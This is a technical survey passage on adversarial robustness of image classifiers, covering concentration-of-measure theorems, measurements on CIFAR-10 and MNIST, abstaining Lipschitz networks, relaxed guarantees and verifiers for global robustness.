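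Mathematicians call this effect concentration of measure. In any single direction, nearly all inputs lie within two or three units of the middle. Their total distance from the middle is large only because small distances in hundreds of directions add up. A decision boundary with even 1% of the inputs behind it must therefore lie close to the middle, and so close to most inputs.

Reducing the error rate from one in a hundred to one in a million only roughly doubles the distance at which half of all inputs can reach an error, from 2.33 to 4.75.

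*Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (Prescott, Zhang and Evans, 2021) extended the inequality to other norms, including ℓ∞. For the same independent numbers, the best arrangement is still a flat boundary at right angles to one axis, and the formula is unchanged. But in ℓ∞, an ε of 2.33 lets every number change by more than twice its standard deviation, which is a drastic alteration. This geometry therefore helps an attacker far less with small ℓ∞ perturbations than with small ℓ2 ones.

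### Theorems for idealised data

In 2018 several groups used this geometry to prove theorems about adversarial examples. The theorems hold for all classifiers, but each assumes something about where the inputs come from.

For the two spheres, Gilmer and colleagues proved that if a model misclassifies a fixed share of the inner sphere, the average distance from a random point to the nearest error is at most proportional to 1/√n, where n is the number of dimensions. For a sphere of radius 1 in 500 dimensions and an error rate of 1%, they estimate that this average can be at most about 0.10.

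They also trained a network with two hidden layers on 50 million points in 500 dimensions, and it made no errors on 20 million random test points. An attack restricted to the sphere still found errors, at an average distance of 0.18 from random points on the inner sphere. The closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. They then trained 60 networks of three designs, the largest with 29 million parameters. Whenever the error rate was high enough to measure, the distance to the nearest error was close to the theoretical optimum, so on this data a network can increase that distance only by making fewer errors.

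Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, showed that the argument doesn't depend on spheres or normal distributions. All it needs is a space in which any set holding half the inputs lies close to almost all the others. Their proof has two steps:

1. Suppose that at least half of the inputs were further than some distance b from every error. Those inputs form a set of mass at least one half, so almost everything lies within b of them. If the error set has more mass than the small remainder, some error must lie within b of one of them, which is a contradiction. So more than half of all inputs lie within b of an error.
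2. The inputs near an error now form a set of mass over one half, so a second short move takes in almost all the rest.

One case covers inputs with n independent entries of any kind, where the distance is the number of entries changed. Suppose a classifier on 3,072 such entries has an error rate of 1%. The inequality for this case implies that an attacker who can change 128 entries, about 4% of the total, can cause an error on at least half of the inputs. This figure doesn't apply to photographs, because neighbouring pixels tend to match and so are far from independent.

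When an input's entries are independent, the difficulty of finding the errors also gives little protection. *Computational Concentration of Measure* (2019) gives attacks that find them in polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size.

These results start from a classifier that already makes some errors, and a perfect classifier escapes them. The theorem in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, by Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), has no such escape, because it concerns any change of answer, right or wrong. It assumes that a generator produces the images from lists of independent normal numbers. The generator must also be smooth: when its input moves by some distance, the image moves by at most K times as much, where K is its Lipschitz constant. If no class takes up more than half of the images, the share of images with a different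 answer within ε is at least

1 − √(π/2)·exp(−(ε/K)²/2).

For ε = 2K this is about 83%. If the generator takes 100 numbers and keeps lengths roughly unchanged, so that K is about 1, a distance of 2K is about a fifth of a typical image's norm. With an equally smooth generator that takes many more numbers, 2K would be a tiny fraction of a typical image's norm. The theorem would apply to human eyesight too, so Fawzi and colleagues conclude that if small changes don't fool people, real images can't come from a generator that is both very smooth and very high-dimensional.

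Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, avoided the generator and worked directly with images whose pixels lie between 0 and 1. Their assumption is that no class is packed too tightly. Let U be the density of a class at its densest point, relative to an even spread over the whole space. If the classifier gives that class at most half the space, a random member of the class is either misclassified or has an adversarial example within an ℓ2 distance ε, with probability at least

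1 − U·exp(−2πε²)/(2πε).

With an even spread, U is 1, and at ε = 1 the probability is at least 99.97%. Real images are far from evenly spread. If a class filled a box covering only half the range of each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 picture, U would be 2 to the power 3,072, and the bound would guarantee nothing until ε reached about 18, a third of the longest distance between any two images. In ℓ∞, the simple form of the bound guarantees nothing at ε = 8/255, even when U is 1. Shafahi and colleagues found sets that nearly match their ℓ∞ bound, so a better proof could not improve it much.

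They list other ways out, including a classifier that may answer "don't know", which lets the attacker force refusals instead of errors.

*Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) applies similar geometry to networks with random weights rather than to every possible classifier. *From Approximation to Emergence* presents the sphere theorem as a warning about geometry and expresses doubt that the theorem alone explains adversarial examples in practice.

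### Measurements on real images

Whether the theorems apply to photographs depends on whether real images are concentrated in this sense. Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Empirically Measuring Concentration* by looking for a set that contains a given share of real images but has few others within ε of it. If such a set exists, a classifier could in principle make all its errors there, and most images would be more than ε from any error. For ℓ∞, they drew boxes around dense clusters of training images and used the region outside all the boxes as the error set. They then evaluated this set on test images.

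The table compares these constructed error sets with networks that other researchers trained to resist attack. For the constructed sets, "Reachable" is the share of test images with an error within ε. For the networks, it is the attack success rate.

| Images | ε | Constructed set: errors | Constructed set: reachable | Trained network: errors | Trained network: reachable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
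| MNIST | 0.3 (ℓ∞) | 1.35% | 8.28% | 1.20% | 10.70% |
| MNIST | 1.5 (ℓ2) | 1.08% | 2.12% | 1.00% | 20.00% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 (ℓ∞) | 14.22% | 29.21% | 12.70% | 52.96% |

For MNIST in ℓ∞, the network is almost as robust as the constructed set. In the other two rows it is far less robust, although its error rate is slightly lower. Concentration can't account for this difference, because the constructed set is more robust on the same images.

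The constructed sets give only an upper limit on how many inputs geometry forces to be vulnerable, and a better search can lower it. Prescott and colleagues replaced boxes with half-spaces, which have a single flat boundary. For CIFAR-10 at a perturbation size of 8/255, this raised the share of images that could be robust from about 82% to above 93%. They conclude that concentration should not be considered the main cause of adversarial vulnerability, at least for the image datasets they tested.

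An MNIST experiment by Gilmer and colleagues helps explain why flat walls do so well. Digits vary a great deal in a few directions and hardly at all in most others. They put a wall across the direction of greatest variation, with 1% of the images behind it, and the average ℓ2 distance from an image to the wall was 6.59. An ordinary convolutional network with a 0.7% error rate had an average distance of only 1.3 to its nearest error. With the wall across a direction in which digits barely vary, the average distance was 0.084, although only 0.01% of the images lay behind it. A model that makes a few errors in such a direction has errors close to almost every image.

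This evidence has two limits. The error set is constructed rather than taken from a trained classifier, and Mahloujifar and colleagues warn that finding a classifier to match it may be much harder or even infeasible. The method also counts only errors, so it assumes that a small change to a picture never changes its true class. If a picture of a frog and a picture of a truck lay within ε of each other, even a perfect classifier would not be locally robust at either.

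### How far apart are real classes?

The certificates in the 2026 verification competition give some direct evidence on this. If a network gives two pictures different answers and both have certificates for the same ε, the pictures must be more than 2ε apart. Otherwise the picture halfway between them would lie within ε of both, and the network would have to give it both answers.

For one CIFAR-10 network, Ladner and colleagues certified 3,549 correctly classified test pictures at ε = 8/255, the usual value for CIFAR-10. Any two of these pictures from different classes therefore differ by more than 2ε, or 16/255, in at least one pixel value. The exception to the boundary proof holds for these pictures, because the network itself is locally robust at every one of them.

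This evidence covers only the pictures that the network could certify, which are probably the easier ones, and gives no distance for the other 6,451. A successful attack on one of these pictures shows that this network's boundary is close to it, but the nearest picture of another class may still be far away. A finite collection also cannot prove a gap between all possible frogs and all possible trucks, since a larger collection may contain a closer pair.

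### What training adds

If the classes are well separated and concentration is weak, most of the vulnerability of image networks must come from the networks themselves. Gilmer and colleagues observed this kind of vulnerability on their two spheres, which can be classified without error. One of their networks squares its hidden values, so its decision boundary is an ellipsoid with 500 coefficients. It makes no errors on the spheres if and only if all 500 lie between 0.59 and 1. The network learned a perfect boundary when it had an unlimited supply of fresh training points. When it was trained on a million points, well over half of its coefficients fell outside that range, even though it made no errors on 20 million random test points.

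The team also started the network from a perfect boundary and then trained it as usual. After 1,000 steps, attacks could find errors again. Training lowers the average loss, and here it did so by bending the boundary in places that random inputs almost never reach. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) argues that its approach gives a nearly perfect robust classifier on the same data, even from a modest number of examples, although the problem is extremely difficult for standard networks in high dimensions.

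Shafahi and colleagues tested the common idea that high resolution makes classifiers vulnerable by enlarging MNIST images. They replaced each pixel with a block of identical pixels, which adds dimensions but no information. They proved that doubling the width and height exactly doubles the ℓ2 perturbation needed to defeat every possible classifier. The norm of the images also doubles, so the limit stays the same relative to the norm. Networks with ordinary training still became much easier to fool on the larger images. With adversarial training, in which the network also learns from attacked images, the perturbation needed doubled, as the theorem predicts.

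The content of the pictures matters more than their size. CIFAR-10 pictures have 3,072 values and MNIST digits enlarged to 56 by 56 pixels have 3,136, but networks for CIFAR-10 were far more vulnerable, with or without adversarial training. Shafahi and colleagues suggest that photographs are more varied than digits and so more spread out, which would lower the maximum robustness any classifier could achieve. The later measurements of concentration weaken that explanation, at least in ℓ∞.

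Fawzi and colleagues compared their bound with the results of attacks on networks. For CIFAR-10, the bound implies that a change of at most a tenth of the image's norm can alter the classifier's answer on at least a quarter of images. Attacks succeeded on a quarter of images with changes of about 0.02% of the norm in an ordinary network and 0.2% in an adversarially trained one. Some of the gap may arise because the bound is loose, since it relies on a conservative estimate of the generator's smoothness.

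Another part of their comparison doesn't rely on that estimate. They measured how many times larger an attacker's change to a picture must be if the result has to be a picture the generator could produce. They proved that this ratio never needs to be more than two, because a classifier can first replace any picture with the nearest one from the generator. For the ordinary CIFAR-10 network the ratio was about 30, so being able to use pictures the generator couldn't produce helped the attacker far more than it had to.

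Geometry guarantees a decision boundary with non-robust inputs on both sides, and no training method or verifier can remove those inputs. But the boundary doesn't have to pass close to most photographs. The better arrangements that Mahloujifar and colleagues and Prescott and colleagues found are so far only sets of points, and whether a learning algorithm can find a network to match them is an open question.

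## What is gained if the model may abstain near the boundary?

No training method can remove the decision boundary, but a developer can stop the model from answering near it. Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, built a version of global robustness on this idea. They gave the model an extra output, "no answer", and required that

for all inputs x and x′ with ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε, either F(x) = F(x′) or at least one of the two gets "no answer".

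Plain local robustness at every input is impossible because if an image of a frog is changed into an image of a truck in small steps, the model's answer must change at some step. Under the new definition, the answer can change from "frog" to "no answer" and later from "no answer" to "truck". The definition forbids only a change from one class to another in a single step of size ε, so it holds if the strip of abstentions between any two classes is too wide to cross in one step.

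The model's output still changes at the edge of the strip where it abstains. A tiny change to an input there can turn an answer into "no answer", but it cannot turn one class into another.

### An extra score for "no answer"

The width of the strip comes from a Lipschitz constant. Let j be the class with the highest score at x, and let i be any other class. The score gap is the score of j minus the score of i. Let K be an upper limit on how fast this gap can change, so that moving the input by a distance d changes the gap by at most K·d. The constant may differ from one pair of classes to another. The model then works in three steps:

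1. Compute the scores and find the top class j.
2. For each other class i, add ε·K to its score. The largest result is the "no answer" score. If K is the same for all pairs, this is the runner-up's score plus ε·K.
3. Answer j if its score is higher than the "no answer" score. Otherwise abstain.

If the model answers j, every score gap is larger than ε·K. A change of size ε or less can reduce a gap by at most ε·K, so every gap stays positive and j keeps the highest score. The classifier without the extra output is therefore locally robust at every input that gets an answer.

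If the model answers two inputs at most 2ε apart, it must also give them the same class, by the halfway-point argument used earlier for certified pictures of different classes. The construction therefore satisfies the definition for 2ε as well as ε, so a developer who needs only ε can use ε/2 in step 2 and abstain less often.

Suppose the input is a single number x, class A has the score x/2 and class B has the score −x/2. For class A, the gap is x and K = 1, and the decision boundary is at 0. Let ε be 0.1. At x = 0.3, A's score is 0.15 and the "no answer" score is −0.15 + 0.1 = −0.05, so the model answers A. At x = 0.05, A's score is 0.025 and the "no answer" score is −0.025 + 0.1 = 0.075, so the model abstains. It abstains whenever |x| ≤ 0.1. Doubling both scores would not narrow this range, because it would double K too. Every input that gets A is therefore more than 0.2 from every input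 that gets B.

### Bounding the constant layer by layer

The exact Lipschitz constant of a large network is hard to compute, so Leino and colleagues use an upper bound, the product of the layers' constants. In the ℓ2 norm, the constant of a linear layer is its spectral norm, the largest factor by which it can stretch a change in its input. ReLU never stretches a change, so its constant is 1.

The two-input network from the discussion of bound propagation outputs ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2) and answers A when the output is above 1. The first layer stretches every change by √2 and the final sum stretches changes by at most √2, so K is at most 2. With ε = 0.1 in ℓ2, the model must abstain when the output is within 0.2 of 1. It answers A at (0.8, 0.2), (0.65, 0.35) and (0.61, 0.51), where the outputs are 1.6, 1.3 and 1.22, and abstains at (0.55, 0.45), where the output is 1.1. Abstaining there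 is justified because the boundary is only 0.05 away, which is less than ε.

At (0.4, 0.75), however, the model abstains needlessly. The output is 1.15, which is too close to 1 to certify with K = 2. But the second neuron is off around this input, so the output changes at a rate of at most √2 there, and the boundary is about 0.106 away. A single constant for the whole input space must be large enough for the steepest region, so it can overstate how fast the output changes elsewhere.

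Multiplying the layers' constants can give a much looser bound. Suppose one layer multiplies x1 by 10 and x2 by 0.1, and the next layer does the reverse. Together they leave every input unchanged, so the true constant is 1, but the product of the layers' constants is 10 × 10 = 100. With K = 100, the one-number model above would abstain for |x| ≤ 10 instead of |x| ≤ 0.1.

For a CIFAR-10 network with ordinary training, Leino and colleagues calculated a bound of more than ten million. At an ℓ2 perturbation size of 36/255, the network would have to abstain unless its score gap was above a million. Real gaps are far smaller. In an example from *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), an ordinary image network had a gap of 10.2 at one CIFAR-10 picture, and the gap fell to zero within a distance of about 0.07.

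### Training a network to abstain less

Since "no answer" is formally one more class, a developer can train the network with a standard method and count "no answer" as wrong for every training picture. Each abstention adds to the loss, which pushes training towards wider score gaps and a smaller K. With a variant of this method, Leino and colleagues reduced the bound for a CIFAR-10 network to 15.8. A search for places where that network's scores change quickly found a rate of 11.0, so the bound was at most about 1.4 times too high. They estimate that using 11.0 instead would have raised certified accuracy from 58% to 64%, though 11.0 is not a proven upper limit.

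They also proved that if a classifier can certify a finite set of inputs using a separate constant for each neighbourhood, some other classifier gives those inputs the same answers and can certify all of them using one constant for the whole space. The second classifier assigns each point the class of the nearest input in the set, and its score grows steadily with distance from the boundary. Training may not find such a classifier, however.

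Later designs limit the constant of every layer to 1. Brau and colleagues describe three ways to do this:

- a penalty during training that pulls each weight matrix towards an orthogonal one, which preserves the length of every change;
- a formula that converts whatever numbers the network learns into a matrix that cannot stretch anything;
- training steps that move only from one orthogonal matrix to another.

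Orthogonal layers avoid the false factor of 100 in the example above because no layer stretches a change that the next one shrinks. Many of these networks also replace ReLU, which can erase part of a change, with functions that only sort numbers or flip their signs. Attention, the central operation of transformers, has no finite Lipschitz constant. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

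The bound must be a true upper limit. The power method, a common way to estimate a spectral norm, approaches the norm from below, so stopping it early makes K too small and can produce false certificates. Gram iteration avoids this problem by approaching the norm from above. Rounding can also produce false certificates, as Murray shows in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026).

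Randomized smoothing is also a Lipschitz method. Brau and colleagues point out that if Φ⁻¹(pA) and Φ⁻¹(pB) are used as the scores for the two leading classes, the gap between them has a Lipschitz constant of at most 2/σ for any base classifier. Dividing the gap by 2/σ gives exactly the smoothing radius.

### Accuracy from 2021 to 2026

The first networks of this kind, which Leino and colleagues called GloRo Nets, had the best strict certificates of their time on several standard tests. On handwritten digits, one network was 99.0% accurate and had a certified accuracy of 95.7% at an ℓ2 perturbation size of 0.3. A second was 97.0% accurate and had a certified accuracy of 62.8% at a size of 1.58.

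Checking an input takes little more computation than running the network once, because K is fixed after training. A GloRo Net certified the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images in 0.4 seconds. Smoothing took more than ten hours but had higher certified accuracy, 64.2% against 58.4%.

Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) scaled the approach up to two billion parameters in *LipNeXt* by keeping the weight matrices orthogonal throughout training and replacing convolutions with shifts of the image features. The table compares their results with those of the GloRo Net and of BRONet, a strong Lipschitz network from 2025. "Accuracy" is the accuracy of the underlying classifier when it never abstains.

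| Network | Images | ε (ℓ2) | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | Possible abstention rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloRo Net (2021) | CIFAR-10 | 36/255 | 77.0% | 58.4% | 18.6% to 41.6% |
| BRONet (2025) | CIFAR-10 | 36/255 | 87.2% | 78.3% | 8.9% to 21.7% |
| LipNeXt (2026) | CIFAR-10 | 36/255 | 92.7% | 81.7% | 11.0% to 18.3% |
| LipNeXt (2026) | CIFAR-10 | 108/255 | 92.7% | 55.8% | 36.9% to 44.2% |
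| BRONet (2025) | ImageNet | 36/255 | 52.3% | 40.7% | 11.6% to 59.3% |
| LipNeXt (2026) | ImageNet | 36/255 | 57.0% | 41.2% | 15.8% to 58.8% |
| LipNeXt (2026) | ImageNet | 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% | 18.6% to 77.6% |

The last column follows from the two before it. In the third row, the network classifies 92.7% of the pictures correctly, but only 81.7% of all the pictures are both correctly classified and certified, so it must abstain on the 11.0% that it classifies correctly but cannot certify. It may or may not abstain on the 7.3% that it misclassifies.

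Progress on CIFAR-10 has been large, partly because the two newer networks also trained on generated images. On ImageNet at 36/255, LipNeXt's certified accuracy is only half a point higher than BRONet's. LipNeXt has over 20 times as many parameters, but BRONet had extra generated images to train on and LipNeXt did not. The gain is larger at ε = 1, where an earlier Lipschitz network reached 14.2%. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) still ranks Lipschitz networks and randomized smoothing as the leading certified methods for ℓ2.

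These perturbations are small. An attacker who spreads an ℓ2 change of 36/255 evenly over a CIFAR-10 picture changes each color value in a pixel by less than one brightness step. The method also suits ℓ2 better than ℓ∞, for which Leino and colleagues found the layer-by-layer bound loose.

### The abstention rate and relaxed guarantees

A model that always abstains satisfies the definition, so the guarantee means little without the abstention rate on realistic data. Certified accuracy alone does not determine that rate.

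In *Relaxing Local Robustness*, Leino and Fredrikson (2021) measured it directly and proposed a way to reduce it when some confusions are harmless. If a photograph could show either a leopard or a jaguar, a user may not mind that a small change swaps the two labels, as long as it can't produce "bus".

Under the relaxed top-k guarantee, the model may answer with a set of classes, up to a fixed maximum size. An input qualifies if, for some k no larger than that maximum, its k highest-scoring classes remain the same set everywhere within ε. Suppose the scores are 5.0 for leopard, 4.9 for jaguar and 1.0 for bus, and no gap can change by more than 0.5 within ε. The gap between leopard and jaguar is too small to certify "leopard" alone, but both are at least 3.9 ahead of bus, so the model can answer "leopard or jaguar". It abstains only if no top-k set of an allowed size stays the same throughout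 ε.

The guarantee has to let k vary by input rather than fix it in advance. With scores of 5.0, 1.1 and 1.0, for example, the top class is safe but the top two are not, because the second and third scores are nearly tied.

The next table gives results for ε = 0.141 (36/255) in ℓ2. EuroSAT is a dataset of satellite images in ten classes. A relaxed model is right if the set it returns contains the true class. The last column is 100% minus the other two.

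| Images | Guarantee | Abstains | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EuroSAT | One class | 20.4% | 74.9% | 4.7% |
| EuroSAT | Up to 3 classes | 7.3% | 90.8% | 1.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | One class | 64.0% | 28.1% | 7.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | Up to 5 classes | 56.2% | 36.0% | 7.8% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | One class | 63.9% | 22.4% | 13.7% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | Up to 5 classes | 44.7% | 27.7% | 27.6% |

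The one-class model for CIFAR-100 gives an answer for only 36% of the pictures. It gets 78% of those right, while the underlying classifier is right on 47% of all pictures, so on this data abstention removes mistakes as well as correct answers. The remaining mistakes carry the same guarantee as the correct answers because the guarantee, like any certificate, covers only consistency, not correctness.

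The relaxation works well on EuroSAT, where one picture often contains two kinds of land. The one-class model abstained on 39% of the highway pictures, and the relaxed model could certify 72% of those, often with a set such as "highway" and "annual crop". On Tiny-ImageNet, the relaxed model abstains less than the one-class model, but most of the extra answers are sets that don't include the true class.

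A developer can restrict the sets to groups of classes chosen in advance, which Leino and Fredrikson call affinity sets. Allowing confusion only with highways and rivers, and between two kinds of crop, reduced abstentions on EuroSAT from 20.4% to 15.1%.

### What an attacker can still do

In the one-number example, an attacker who may move an input by 0.1 can push 0.15 down to 0.05. The model then abstains, which satisfies the definition but may still serve the attacker's purpose. *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors* (Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, 2021) showed that an attacker can make a certified model abstain on most inputs, which shifts the work to its fallback, such as a human operator.

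Abstention also gives limited protection against wrong answers. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, considered models that answer an unaltered input correctly and, after any change of up to ε, either answer correctly or abstain. Any such model can be turned into a classifier that always answers and is robust for changes of up to ε/2:

1. If the model answers the altered input, copy its answer.
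2. If it abstains, search within ε/2 of the altered input for one that it does answer, and copy that answer.

The search can always succeed, because the original input is within its range. Any input it finds is within ε of the original, so the answer for that input is correct. Tramèr also proved the converse, so the option to abstain can at most double the perturbation size that a model withstands. In the one-number example, for an input just above 0.1, a change of a little over 0.1 crosses the decision boundary, but getting the answer B takes a change of a little over 0.2.

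The search may need an impractical amount of computing, so abstention can still reduce the computing needed to run a robust model. But Tramèr's result is a good reason to doubt very strong claims for detectors of adversarial examples. The claims for 12 of 14 published detectors implied a classifier far more robust than any known at the time, and later tests broke many of these detectors.

Wider abstention also leaves more ordinary inputs unanswered. Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti (2021), in *Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining*, proved that in two-class problems, robustness trades off against performance on unaltered inputs, whichever abstention region the developer chooses. *An Analysis of Robustness of Non-Lipschitz Networks* (2020) reports a similar trade-off for an algorithm with an adjustable threshold, where settings that make it succeed more often against attacks also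 make it answer "don't know" more often.

### Decision trees and other classifiers

A developer can apply the definition without Lipschitz constants by pairing any classifier with a sound verifier and returning an answer only when the verifier certifies the input. For a large network, though, bound propagation with branching may take many minutes per input, and the model abstains whenever the verifier times out.

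Decision trees need a different method from neural networks because they have no finite Lipschitz constant. A tree applies a series of tests, such as whether a number is above 10, and its answer can jump at each threshold. Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Robustness*, analyse the trees without test data to find a stable region, where no permitted change can alter the answer. The abstaining model copies the original classifier inside that region and gives no answer outside it. If two inputs within ε of each other both get answers, the first is in the stable region, so the second must have the same class. The argument works for any classifier with a known stable region, without retraining.

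An ensemble combines the answers of several trees, often by majority vote. Suppose three trees vote "yes" when a number is above 10, 11 and 14 respectively, and an attacker can change the number by up to 0.5. At 10, the attacker can change the first tree's vote, but the other two vote "no" anywhere from 9.5 to 10.5, so the ensemble's answer is stable. At 11, the first tree always votes "yes" and the third always votes "no", so the attacker can change the majority by changing the second tree's vote, and the model must abstain.

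In a large ensemble, the number of branch combinations to check grows exponentially with the number of trees, so Calzavara and colleagues compute a smaller region that they can prove stable. Like a loose Lipschitz bound, this keeps the guarantee valid but makes the model abstain on some inputs whose predictions no permitted change could alter.

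## Can a trained classifier be proved robust wherever it is confident?

The abstaining networks of Leino and colleagues need an extra output and special training. An ordinary classifier's confidence already provides a similar warning, because it usually falls as an input approaches the decision boundary. A developer could therefore leave the network unchanged and try to prove that it is locally robust at every input where its confidence exceeds some threshold. The proof would cover new inputs too, so an operator could certify one by running the network once and checking that its confidence exceeds the threshold.

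### Limiting the change in scores

The earliest definition for a whole input region doesn't mention the classifier's answer. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, call a network globally robust in a region if

for all x and x′ in the region with ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε, every class score changes by less than s,

where s is a limit that the developer chooses. A useful classifier can meet this condition. Two inputs on opposite sides of the boundary may get different answers, as long as their scores are nearly the same.

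If every score changes by less than s, the margin changes by less than 2s, so every input with a margin of at least 2s keeps its answer. This partly answers the objection in *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness* (Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen, 2024) that a limit on scores misses what matters for a classifier, which is whether the answer changes.

One such statement can cover many inputs, as the two-input network from the discussion of bound propagation shows. The network answers A when its output is above 1. Changing each input by up to 0.1 changes the output by at most 0.2 from any starting point in the unit square. Every point with an output above 1.2 is therefore locally robust at ε = 0.1, including (0.8, 0.2), (0.65, 0.35) and (0.61, 0.51), which earlier needed separate proofs. A lower threshold would include points that are not robust. For example, (0.59, 0.3) has an output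 of 1.18, but an attacker can move it to (0.49, 0.3), where the output is 0.98 and the answer is B.

### Requiring robustness only above a threshold

Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues (2024), in *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence*, put the threshold into the definition itself. For a confidence threshold τ, they require that

for all x and x′ with ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε, if the confidence at x is above τ, then F(x′) = F(x).

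Confidence here is the softmax probability of the top class. Softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total, so the results add up to 1. With two classes, the confidence is 1/(1 + e^(−m)), where m is the margin. Confidences of 0.75, 0.9 and 0.99 correspond to margins of 1.10, 2.20 and 4.60. With more classes, a confidence above τ requires at least the margin that gives τ with two classes, so a proof for all inputs with at least that margin also covers all inputs with confidence above τ.

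For each class, Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen look for the smallest margin that guarantees robustness. If the network classifies an input as a 2 with at least the margin found for that class, no permitted change to the input alters the classification. A targeted version rules out only changes to particular classes, such as from 2 to 3. The guarantee applies to the class the network assigns, not the true class, so the guarantee for 2 covers random noise classified as a 2 with a large enough margin, but not a real 2 that is misclassified or has too small a margin.

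### When only one of the two answers is confident

In June 2026, Athavale and colleagues proposed a weaker, symmetric version of the 2024 definition. They call the 2024 definition asymmetric because it requires confidence at x but not at x′. The symmetric version is violated only if the classifier gives x and x′ different answers, both with confidence above τ.

In their example, the input is a single number x, and the two classes have scores x and 0. The decision boundary is at x = 0, and the confidence reaches 0.75 at |x| = 1.10. Let τ be 0.75 and ε be 1.5.

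- The symmetric property holds. Confident answers for the first class start at 1.10 and those for the second at −1.10. These points are 2.20 apart, so a change of 1.5 can't connect them.
- The asymmetric property fails. At x = 1.1 the confidence is just above 0.75, and a change of 1.5 leads to −0.4, where the model gives the other answer with a confidence of 0.60.

To satisfy the asymmetric property at ε = 1.5, the threshold would have to be about 0.82. The symmetric property holds from about 0.68.

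If an operator treats every answer with a confidence of τ or less as "no answer", the symmetric property is the same guarantee that Leino and colleagues gave their abstaining networks. Athavale and colleagues defend the property on this basis. For example, if altering a few pixels changes the answer from "dog" at 95% confidence to "cat" at 60%, a system that rejects answers below 80% will not act on the new answer. The property does not protect a system that acts on every answer from such a change.

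The property also permits the reverse change. An attacker can start at −0.4, where the model's confidence is low, and move the input to 1.1, where the model gives the other answer with enough confidence to be accepted. The asymmetric property rules this out because it requires a confident answer to match the answer at every input within ε, including the attacker's starting point.

### Why the proof is harder than for one input

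Proving robustness over the whole input space requires comparing two runs of the network, on x and x′, with neither input fixed, whereas certifying a single input only requires comparing one known answer with the answers in a small box around that input.

A standard approach is to place two copies of the network side by side and verify them as one larger network. This turns 20 unstable neurons into 40, which raises the number of possible cases from about a million to about a trillion. The larger region also makes more neurons unstable. In the two-input network, the second neuron is stable in the box around (0.8, 0.2) but not over the whole unit square, where x1 − x2 runs from −1 to 1. In 2017, Katz and colleagues could verify local robustness for networks with several hundred nodes, but they could verify their global property only for networks with a few dozen.

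Treating the two runs separately also throws away the fact that x and x′ are close together. For the unit square, zonotopes give output bounds of 0 and 3 for each run, which would allow the two outputs to differ by 3. A verifier gets a much better result by following the difference itself through the layers:

1. Each input changes by at most 0.1, so x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 each change by at most 0.2.
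2. ReLU never enlarges a change, so each hidden neuron changes by at most 0.2.
3. The output is the sum of the two neurons, so it changes by at most 0.4.

This proves that answer A is robust wherever the output is above 1.4. The method is conservative, since the exact threshold is 1.2, but it covers every pair of nearby inputs in the square with three lines of arithmetic.

The verifier SABRE, from *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), tightens such bounds by splitting into cases according to whether the difference between the two runs at a neuron is positive or negative. If the input to a ReLU changes by d, its output changes in the same direction by between 0 and d. Once the sign is known, these limits are enough to bound the difference tightly.

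Fukuda and colleagues tested SABRE on 817 problems about the change in scores. RaVeN, an earlier method without splitting, solved 115 of them, and SABRE solved another 204. The largest network had 9,518 neurons, far more than the networks in work on confidence thresholds. For images, the region was a box around one seed picture, in which every pixel value was within 12/256 of the seed's, so a proof for that box does not cover the rest of the image space. Only the problems for ACAS Xu, the aircraft collision-avoidance networks, used the operating ranges defined in the original benchmark.

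### VHAGaR and the smallest sufficient margin

Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen built a verifier called VHAGaR to find the smallest sufficient margin. Standard optimization software can't search for this margin directly, because it must satisfy a condition on every input and every permitted change. VHAGaR instead computes the largest margin at which the network still has an adversarial example. The two margins differ only by the computer's rounding step.

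The second question fits mixed-integer programming, a standard way to optimize a quantity under linear constraints when some variables must be whole numbers. VHAGaR encodes two copies of the network and gives each ReLU a variable that is 1 when the neuron is on and 0 when it is off. The solver then narrows the answer from both sides:

- Every adversarial example that it finds gives a lower bound, because the sufficient margin must be higher than the margin of that example.
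- Every proof that no adversarial example exists above some margin gives an upper bound.

A user can stop the solver at any time and use its current bounds. Inputs with margins above the upper bound are proved robust. Thresholds below the lower bound are known to be too low, and thresholds between the two bounds are undecided.

Two additions make the search practical. The first uses relations between the two copies of the network. For example, if the attacker may only blacken one pixel, every neuron that doesn't depend on that pixel has the same value in both copies, so one on/off variable can serve for both. The second is an attack that starts from up to 10,000 inputs with widely varying margins and changes them to find inputs that have a high margin but are still vulnerable, which gives a good lower bound early on. In tests on two MNIST networks, VHAGaR was 78.6 times faster than the same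 program without these additions.

The evaluation used networks with 20 to 2,077 neurons. With a three-hour limit, the gap between the lower and upper bounds averaged 1.9, compared with 154.7 for Marabou, a general verifier that the team adapted to the task. These gaps are in units of score, and the highest margin a network could produce ranged from 3.3 to 147. In the main results, Marabou's upper bound always exceeded the highest possible margin, so it proved nothing about any input.

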